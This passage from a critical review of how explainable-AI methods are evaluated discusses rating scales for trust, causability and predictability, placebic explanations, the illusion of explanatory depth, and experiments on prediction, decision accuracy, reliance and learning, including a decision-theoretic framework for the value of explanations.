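The evidence for Hoffman and colleagues' companion scale for trust is weaker. They took its eight statements mostly from older scales and assert that it is reliable because the statements resemble those in highly reliable scales. But alpha depends on how strongly responses to a particular set of statements correlate, so a new selection needs its own test. One statement concerns trust in the tool's answers, but others concern its speed and whether the user likes it, and a user could find a tool fast and pleasant without believing its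 answers.

### Causability and predictability

*Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* distinguishes explainability, which is the technical task of highlighting the parts of a model that affected a decision, from causability, which concerns whether a person gains a causal understanding from the explanation. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) then proposed a questionnaire for medicine, the System Causability Scale, modeled on the format of a popular usability questionnaire. Users rate ten statements, such as "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

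*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* illustrates its questionnaire with one doctor's ratings of a tool for estimating the risk of heart disease, which produced a score of 0.86. The example shows how to calculate a score but not what the score means. Only two of the ten statements mention causes. Users also rate whether the explanations arrived "in a timely and efficient manner", so the same explanations could get a higher causability score on a faster computer.

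Researchers have since adapted the scale for other uses. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) produced an Italian version. They translated the statements into Italian and back, collected ratings of their content and interviewed users about them. These steps can show that Italians understand the statements and consider them relevant. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, researchers gave experts an adapted version and then interviewed them about their answers.

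Readers also need something to compare a score with. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average score on a scale from 0 to 1. But the lowest possible score is 0.20, because each statement gets at least 1 point, and a person who answers every question neutrally scores 0.60. The 0.68 may come from the usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is usually treated as average. If so, it doesn't show what score is normal for causability.

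Schuff and colleagues developed their scale much more thoroughly. It measures perceived system predictability, or how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. They started with 60 statements, based partly on what 40 online workers had written about understanding and predicting AI systems.

1. Six experts in AI and human-computer interaction rated each statement for relevance and clarity, which led to a revised list of 40.
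2. Twenty online workers put each statement into their own words and said how they had arrived at their answers. This reduced the list to 16. Some workers said they felt neutral but chose 5 out of 7, so the researchers gave every point on the scale a verbal label.
3. Five more workers tested the new version, and 12 statements remained.
4. Two hundred people used the 12 statements to rate an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers kept the six that worked best, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

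Each of the 200 people saw one of five versions of the system. The versions differed in how consistently the system behaved and how many examples it gave. Scores differed between versions as the researchers had expected, although the difference was significant for only six of the ten pairs of versions. Hoffman and colleagues ran the same kind of test with eight volunteers.

### Five constructs and one opinion

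Many studies have users rate their understanding, satisfaction and trust separately, and report a result for each. This makes sense only if people distinguish between the three when they answer. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

In one study, 166 online shoppers compared two kinds of explanation for why an AI system had classified product reviews as fake or genuine. One was a short text written by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. For each of six reviews, participants answered 13 questions by choosing a point on a scale from "much better language-based" to "much better word-highlighting". The questions covered six constructs: understandability, satisfaction, trust, help with the decision, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort required).

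Naveed and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to study the answers. A factor is an unobserved quantity that could explain a pattern in people's answers. If those who strongly favour the text on one question about trust also favour it on the other, a single factor for trust could explain both answers. Researchers specify in advance which questions belong to which factor. A program then estimates how closely the answers follow each factor and how strongly the factors correlate, after allowing for random noise in the answers.

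The questions within each construct were closely related. Each factor explained between 59% and 79% of the variation in its own questions, above the usual minimum of 50%. The constructs must also be distinct from one another, which is called discriminant validity. By a common rule, a factor should explain more of the variation in its own questions than it shares with any other factor. Satisfaction failed this test because it explained 75% of the variation in its questions but shared 98% of its variation with understandability (the square of their 0.99 correlation). Statistically, the questionnaire did not measure satisfaction separately from understandability.

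All ten pairs among the first five constructs failed this test, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.99. Only cognitive load was distinct from the others, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the answers to every specific question.

The wording of the questions may have contributed. One trust question, whether the explanation made participants believe that the AI had made the right decision, was almost the same as one persuasiveness question, whether it convinced them that the review was or was not fake. Cognitive load was also the only construct for which choosing an explanation counted against that explanation, because participants had to choose the one that took *more* effort. Some may have chosen their favourite on these questions too, out of habit, which would lower the correlations and make cognitive load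 look more distinct than it is. Comparing two very different formats side by side probably also encouraged participants to pick a favourite and stick to it.

Participants preferred the text on all six constructs. Naveed and colleagues write that each dimension "independently favored" it, but their own analysis contradicts the word "independently". The study found that people strongly preferred the text and thought it took less effort, and these two results may not be fully separate. The study also provides no evidence about faithfulness. Naveed and colleagues instructed the language model to explain its classification with the cues that people use to spot fake reviews, and they state that they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The highlighted words came from a different classifier.

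Careful development does not remove the problem. Schuff and colleagues compared their predictability scale with an existing one that also covers transparency and understandability, and the scores correlated at 0.86. They regard the scales as overlapping but distinct. However, random noise in the answers lowers any correlation. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (0.87 and 0.85), raises it to about 1. Only the new scale helped to predict how accurately participants could forecast the system's output, which supports the view that the scales are distinct. But both scores were in the same statistical model, and when two predictors overlap this much, their shared predictive power can be attributed to only one of them.

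### Explanations that contain no information

If ratings reflect a general impression, an explanation without content might score as well as an informative one. The idea goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. A researcher approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were given a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and 93% if they were given an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed with the real one.

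Langer and colleagues concluded that people think about the content of a reason only if something prompts them to, such as the size of the favour. The groups asked for the small favour had only 15 or 16 people each. The experiment also measured whether people let a stranger go first, which is quite different from rating an AI system.

Studies of placebic explanations in AI systems have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several. In one, placebic explanations in an app that recommends healthy food raised trust as much as real ones. In another, placebic explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. In a third, people were more confident with meaningful heatmaps than with meaningless ones.

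Shymanski and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a task that few people know how to do, choosing the age at which to claim an American state pension. The best age depends on how long the person will live and, for couples, on what each spouse is entitled to. The researchers divided 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone worked through ten practice cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also received placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another received what the researchers call actionable explanations, which give people new information they can use in other cases, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. All three groups then faced ten new cases without explanations.

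| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Compared with the group without explanations, its errors were not significantly smaller (p = .073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = .036).

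The results only partly support the abstract's claim that users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Participants rated their satisfaction with the AI agent, the agent's explanatory power, and their satisfaction with the practice session, using three statements for each on seven-point scales. Satisfaction with the agent was the same in both groups to within half a point, though this result was barely significant (p = .048). For explanatory power, the researchers could show neither a difference nor equality, though the ratings leaned towards the actionable explanations. The results for the practice session were also inconclusive.

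Two of the three statements about the agent concerned enjoyment, for instance "I enjoyed the AI agent," so it isn't surprising that their ratings failed to detect whether the explanations were informative. The statements about explanatory power were more relevant, and a larger study might find that their ratings do differ between the groups. The experiment is good evidence against using enjoyment as a measure of explanation quality, but weaker evidence against ratings in general. It did not test Hoffman and colleagues' scale, which uses different statements.

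*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, tried the idea with chess puzzles. A placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and an actionable one was that a pawn now attacked both the king and a rook. In the survey, 29 respondents got no explanations, 32 got placebic ones and 35 got actionable ones. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups, but with groups this small, the survey could easily have missed real differences.

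People given actionable explanations did better on later puzzles than people given placebic ones, but not significantly better than people given none. The researchers excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 attempts, from groups of 20, 25 and 25 people. Discarding failed attempts may have removed the people who had learned least, so this result is less secure than the one about pensions.

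Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with any explanation than with none. Neither experiment found this, although the abstract of the chess study presents it as demonstrated. Developers often compare a new explanation method with no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues propose comparing it with an empty explanation of the same length instead, which is a good idea despite these results. If users rate the new method and the empty explanation equally, developers cannot tell from the rating whether their method conveys anything.

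### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also give high ratings because they mistakenly believe they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write a step-by-step account of how each device works, people rated their original understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how devices work than for facts or procedures, perhaps because people seldom have to explain a device and so rarely discover the gaps in their knowledge.

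Michael Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI explanations in 2021. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, people who saw explanations of individual outputs overestimated how well they understood the system, and they rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. After seeing a chart of her SHAP scores, the refused applicant could easily feel that she knows how the bank's model works. If someone then asked her what the model would do with a higher income and a larger loan, she might realise that she can't tell from the chart.

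The timing of a questionnaire affects the result. A bank that asks people to rate an explanation straight after they see it will probably get higher ratings than a bank that first asks them to predict a few decisions. Studies that use the same scale at different times are not comparable, and researchers should at least report when they asked for the ratings.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that the illusion also affected their second study, in which 200 people used a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Random noise in the program made people worse at predicting its output but did not lower their ratings of its predictability. People can easily tell whether a review sounds positive, so participants may have mistaken their own sense of the right answer for knowledge of the program. Participants in the study with coloured shapes had no such sense, and their ratings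 changed with the system's behaviour. This explanation is plausible but untested. Each noisy version also had only 25 users, so a small drop in ratings could have gone undetected.

### What a higher rating supports

Researchers still rely on ratings, and two studies from 2026 show how much can be concluded from them. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to consider five realistic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule ("if these conditions hold, the risk is high") in random order. After each explanation, they rated how much it had increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it, on a scale from −2 to +2.

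All three kinds of explanation had positive average ratings. Attributions scored about 0.2 points higher than the other two on trust and understanding. In a closing questionnaire about each kind in general, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions.

This is reasonable advice on what clinicians would like to see, though a fifth of a point is not much. The study also produced useful findings about presentation. For instance, 30 of the 39 wanted attributions for only the most important features, and 18 wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together. Asking people is the right method for questions like these, because the developer wants to know what they prefer.

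The ratings are weaker evidence about understanding or trust. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are self-reported, and they did not test whether the clinicians could predict the model's output. All five patients were at high risk, so the study could not show whether the explanations would increase trust in false alarms too.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write text explaining charts, which were themselves explanations of other models' outputs. 128 people saw seven charts with the text and without it. After each, they rated two statements on five-point scales, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26. Only 75 of the 128 people passed every check on attention and honesty, but their results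 were similar. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts.

The text reliably made people feel that they understood more, but it is less clear what they were responding to. The language model was told to explain how to read the chart and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart about faulty circuit boards, the text mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it does not explain the output. The circuit boards also showed the largest gain in rated understanding.

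Truss and colleagues report that the text raised trust by 0.255 points, and that higher ratings of understanding accounted for nearly all of that gain (0.239 points). They caution that this does not establish a cause, because they measured understanding without manipulating it separately. The study of fake reviews gives a further reason for caution, because its ratings of understandability and trust correlated at 0.97. If both of Truss and colleagues' statements also reflected one general impression, their analysis would give the same result even if understanding had no effect on trust.

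## Experiments on what people can do with an explanation

Ratings measure how loan officers feel about an explanation. To find out what officers can do with it, researchers have to set tasks that have right answers. A bank might hope that the explanation helps officers predict what its model will do with other applications, make better lending decisions while the model advises them, or learn something about lending that they still know when the model is unavailable.

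None of these guarantees the others. Officers who know that the model refuses nearly all self-employed applicants can predict its output without knowing whether self-employed people default more often. Officers who copy a good model's advice will make better decisions but may learn nothing.

### House prices with and without help

One experiment measured all three outcomes. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model. A control group saw only the model's estimate. The other groups also saw SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one set of changes that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000, such as a living area of 100 square metres instead of 120. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 95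 to 105 square metres.

Participants first saw the model's price for each of 20 houses, along with any explanation, and estimated the true price. They then saw 20 more houses without the model's price or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would give.

| Outcome | Task | Interval counterfactuals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with help | Estimate the true price after seeing the model's price | Smaller errors |
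| Predicting the model | Estimate the model's price before seeing it | No significant difference |
| Learning | Estimate the true price without the model | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues treat smaller errors as better understanding of the model. In their study, interval counterfactuals reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations compared with no explanation (p < .05), and point counterfactuals by about 0.12 (p = .079). Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the data don't support the study's conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the other explanations.

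The smaller errors may not reflect understanding either. In a final task, participants could estimate each price themselves or leave it to the model. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group, at least when participants could see all the facts about the house. The model was usually closer to the true price than participants were, so people could have reduced their errors in the first task just by staying near the model's estimate. Measuring the distance between each participant's estimate and the model's would help show whether they did.

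### Predicting the model

Forward simulation is the usual test of whether people can predict a model's output, but people can pass a poorly designed version without understanding the model. A LIME chart usually shows the model's estimated probability, so anyone who sees the chart for the case being tested can read the answer off it. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by working out the correct answer themselves and ignoring the model.

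Hase and Bansal designed a test that prevents both (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020). The small classifiers they studied are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use versions of the test.

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
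4. They predict the model's output for the same cases as in step 2.

The score is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. The model is wrong on half of the test cases, so someone who always gives the correct answer will predict the model's output only half the time. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. But participants also get a second look at the examples and a second attempt at the questions, which might improve their accuracy anyway. Researchers could measure that effect by taking another group through all four steps without explanations.

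In a counterfactual version of the experiment, participants saw a case, the model's output and a slightly altered copy of the case. They predicted the model's output for the copy, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics took the tests, some of them twice. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that shows a similar known case raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. None of the other three methods produced a significant improvement.

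These results are only weak evidence that explanations helped in the two successful cases and didn't help in the others. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the tests could have missed useful effects. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons by grouping the same data in two ways. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and two did.

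One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail this test without being false. The model classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for simple rules that nearly guarantee an output, gave the presence of "bittersweet" as its rule. The model classified an altered version of the review, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, as negative. The rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it could not help anyone predict the change.

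Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the accuracy of participants' predictions. This range allows for a modest link, but the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not reliably improve their predictions.

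Researchers have since applied the test to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version in which people, and AI models standing in for them, read a model's self-explanation and predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the accuracy of explanations. It presents prediction as a minimal requirement, not as a measure of how well people and AI perform together.

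### From prediction to decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and considered whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers by showing four meals it classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

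In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, participants saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves whether the meal was over the limit. Sixty-five of these participants received explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation contained errors | 40% | 41% |
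| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share preferring this explanation after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring this explanation after deciding | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test gave no reason to choose one explanation over the other. In the decision task, people who saw similar meals were much better at overruling the AI's mistakes, yet most preferred the lists of ingredients. Preferences in the prediction task favored the similar meals, so a developer could not have used them to forecast what people would like in real use.

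Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, so the study shows that a prediction test can mislead but not how often this happens. Participants' overall accuracy on the decision task also did not differ significantly between the two kinds. The difference appeared only in a separate analysis of the cases the AI got wrong.

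They suggest that the tasks gave different results because people predicting an AI must pay attention to its explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. When they asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, so this common research technique could change the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

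*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that people skip explanations. Participants guessed whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The case was easy and the AI agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

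Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. That result includes a group who received no explanations, and the AI was right 73% of the time, so the suggestions alone could account for the gain. A bank that compared its officers' accuracy before and after introducing a model that explains its predictions could wrongly credit the explanations for a gain that came from the predictions.

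### Accepting good and bad advice

Explanations can also raise accuracy just by making people more likely to follow a model's advice. Suppose the model is right about 90 of 100 applications, and an explanation makes officers accept its advice ten percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. They gain nine correct decisions and lose one, so the explanation looks successful even though it has not helped them tell good advice from bad. With a model that is right half the time, the gains and losses would cancel out.

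In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had mostly used AI systems much more accurate than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI, but the AI scored 87% by itself, so participants would have done better to copy it every time. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well.

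Participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores in any of the three tasks.

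The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less. When the AI was unsure, showing people arguments for both answers made them agree with it less often, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

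A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*) asked 4,302 online workers whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some workers saw no prediction, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and the words the model had based it on. For "The external canal is clear, and the tympanic membrane is normal", those words were "normal" and "clear". Workers who saw explanations had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who saw only predictions.

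Explanations helped most on sentences that the group without predictions had misjudged. On these sentences, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 89% when the model was right, and from 25% to 50% when the model was also wrong. Genc and colleagues report that people often reached the right answer when the model cited words irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal". They seem to have taken these words as a sign that the prediction might be wrong.

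The study had 4,302 participants but only 1,048 decisions to analyse, because each worker judged one sentence and the researchers combined the answers by majority vote in groups of at least three. Only 184 of these decisions concerned sentences that the group without predictions had misjudged. We also learn little from majority votes about a patient reading a report alone. The workers were not medical professionals, and the data date from 2019, although the paper appeared in 2025.

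The paper is also inconsistent about when explanations help. According to the abstract, they are more effective when the model is confident, but the regression results show the reverse, with a clear effect for predictions of below-average confidence and almost none for the rest. The regression results could help explain why the paper's finding differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, whose comparison group saw the AI's confidence. In the radiology experiment, the comparison group apparently saw only the prediction. People who saw odd reasons may have inferred that the model was unsure, and a confidence figure could have given them the same information. Adding a confidence figure to both conditions would test this.

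Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The radiology task fits this account because a reader can check that the words "normal" and "clear" support the answer. In the loan case, an officer can check that the applicant's income is £30,000, but no feature attribution will let the officer check whether the applicant would default.

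Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of scoring reliance. An outcome-graded measure counts a mistake whenever a loan officer follows wrong advice. A strategy-graded measure is based on whether following the advice was sensible given what the officer could have known. An officer who follows a model that is right about 95% of similar applications will sometimes make a bad loan, but has not necessarily relied on the model too much. Most of the experiments described here grade outcomes, so they count that loan as a mistake even if following the model was sensible.

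### Learning that outlasts the help

To test what people have learned, researchers remove the feedback and explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used five facts, including the drinker's weight and how much they had drunk. In training, participants answered 40 questions and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit on 3 units of alcohol rather than 4. Another saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only "John is over the limit". All three groups then answered 40 new questions without feedback or explanations.

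Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. All three scores are low, since guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

These averages combine the phases with and without explanations, so they don't measure lasting learning alone. The gap between the groups was about the same in both phases, and Warren and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals raised accuracy without causing learning to carry over from training to testing. That conclusion may be too negative, because participants saw each explanation only after they had answered, so any advantage in training, as in testing, must have come from earlier explanations. The results are compatible with a small benefit that people gained early and kept, but comparing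 the groups in just the testing phase would give better evidence.

Participants improved between the phases on questions about the drinker's sex and whether the drinker had eaten, which have only two possible values. They did not improve on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. The pattern was the same whichever explanation they had seen, so the improvement seems to have come from practice. This suggests that loan applicants may learn more easily from "you have missed a payment" than from an income threshold.

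Warren and colleagues also used Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, which runs from 8 to 40. The counterfactual group averaged 27.8 points, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8. The control group received no reasons, but its score did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' scores. People who saw causal explanations were about as accurate as people who saw counterfactuals, but significantly less satisfied.

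Practice can also make an explanation seem to teach people more than it does. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people with actionable explanations made errors that were 14.5% smaller in the test than in practice, but the errors of people without explanations also shrank, by 11%. If the experiment hadn't included people without explanations, the researchers might have credited the explanations with the whole 14.5% improvement.

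*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the kind of explanation affects learning. Its system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions independently, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not reduce decision accuracy. The experiment supports Miller's advice to answer the question the recipient has in mind. It measured skill, whereas most of the earlier support concerned what people say or prefer.

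*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a similar separation between learning and testing. Participants can ask for help with a model's explanations during a learning phase. They then make predictions without help or feedback, and accurate predictions earn a bonus only in this second phase. But a test at the end of a session, like the one Warren and colleagues used, measures what people remember for a few minutes. To check that its officers keep their skills, a bank would have to test them again after weeks or months.

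### How much an explanation could have helped

If a bank runs a decision experiment and finds that explanations raise officers' accuracy by three percentage points, it cannot tell whether the explanations were poor or there was little room for improvement. The same ambiguity applies to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to estimate how large an improvement was possible.

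Their method starts by turning the use of an explanation into a decision problem with four parts.

- The *actions* are the available choices, here to approve or refuse the loan.
- The *states* are the possible facts that the officer doesn't yet know, here that the applicant would repay or default.
- The *utility*, *u*(*a*, *s*), is the value of taking action *a* when the state is *s*. Let it be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake.
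- The *prior* is the probability of each state before anyone reads the application. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants would repay.

A signal *V* is any information the officer might receive, such as the application or an explanation. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always takes the best action. That person's average score is

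*R*(*V*) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ]

To calculate it, one finds the highest expected utility that any action offers given each possible signal *v*, then averages these utilities according to how often each signal occurs. With no signal, the ideal decision-maker would approve everyone and be right for 60 of every 100 applicants, so the baseline *R*(∅) is 0.60.

Now suppose the applications fall into two equally common types. Of every 50 applicants with steady jobs, 45 would repay. Of every 50 without, 15 would repay and 35 would default. The ideal decision-maker approves applicants with steady jobs and refuses the rest, and is right about 45 + 35 = 80 of every 100 applicants. The benchmark *R*(*X*), where *X* stands for the facts on the application, is therefore 0.80.

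Suppose also that the officers see the application and the model's prediction but no explanation. They approve 60 applicants, of whom 45 would repay, and refuse the other 40, of whom 25 would default, so they are right 70 times. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' decisions, *H*, could do no better than follow them, so *R*(*H*) is 0.70. With explanations, the officers are right 73 times.

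| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that better use of the application could add | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Human-complementary value: the part that officers' decisions don't already capture | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Behavioural value: what the explanations actually added | Score with explanations − score without | 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03 |

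The explanations raised the officers' accuracy by three points out of a possible ten. If the officers had already been right 77 times, the same gain would have taken them to the limit, and a better explanation could not have improved their accuracy further.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision problem. Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. A program calculates the explanation from the application and the model's output, so the explanation adds no information about the applicant. Explanations can help real officers only because officers miss some of the information in an application. To compare explanation methods before a trial, researchers can calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation alone, or with the explanation and the officers' decisions.

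Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the review tasks that Bansal and colleagues had used. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, and their behavioural value was between −0.02 and 0.01. They conclude that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, highlighted words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but *randomly* highlighted words raised it by 7. Behavioural value is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg had suggested with a thought experiment about false highlights.

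The claim about prediction is in tension with Guo and colleagues' criticism of Fok and Weld, which is that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable contains no information about whether a particular loan applicant will repay, but it may lead the loan officer to make better use of what they know. If so, an explanation that scores low for information may still help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that ranking explanations by this score may not match their effectiveness in practice. A low score is a useful warning before an expensive trial, but two reanalysed experiments are too few to show how well the score predicts the trial's outcome.

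### What open-ended uses lack

The framework needs a state that someone can eventually observe, and even lending only partly meets this condition. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Guo and colleagues face the same problem in their main example, where a doctor who decides against a biopsy never learns whether the patient had the disease. They give that choice a fixed utility of 0.5, so the answer depends partly on a number the researcher chose.

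When people disagree on the utilities, a partial solution is to repeat the calculation for a range of them, from those that penalise bad loans most to those that penalise wrongful refusals most, and report the worst result. Officers may also know things that aren't on the application, in which case *R*(*X*) is no longer an upper limit. Researchers can check for this by testing whether adding the officers' decisions to the application improves the ideal decision-maker's score. With text or images, almost every case is unique, so researchers first have to group similar cases, and the benchmark depends on the grouping.

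These remedies all assume that the researcher can list the states and actions in advance. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change fits the framework fairly well. Her actions are the changes she could make, the unknown state is which of them would get the loan approved, and the bank can rerun the model to find out. If she wants to contest the refusal, the state would have to be whether the decision was fair, which she and the bank may dispute. If she only wants to understand the decision, there is no particular action to score.

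The same difficulty arises for engineers who examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it. One test by Guo and colleagues involves judging whether a model's training data contained toxic comments. The question has a yes-or-no answer, which the researchers know because they trained the models. An engineer looking for any kind of fault has no such list of possible answers, and might use an explanation to discover a fault that nobody had thought to list.

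The proof that explanations add no information assumes that the input and output determine the explanation. This assumption can fail when the unknown is something about the model itself, because an explanation based on internal activity can differ between two models that give the same output for the same input. Such an explanation could tell even an ideal investigator something new.

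## Field studies of explanations in use

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers decided what participants should do with an explanation. Field researchers watch or interview people who have their own work to do, so they can discover uses nobody thought to test. The most detailed recent example comes from a Norwegian hospital, where developers had built a model without knowing what its users would want explained.

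### Nine infants and a graph

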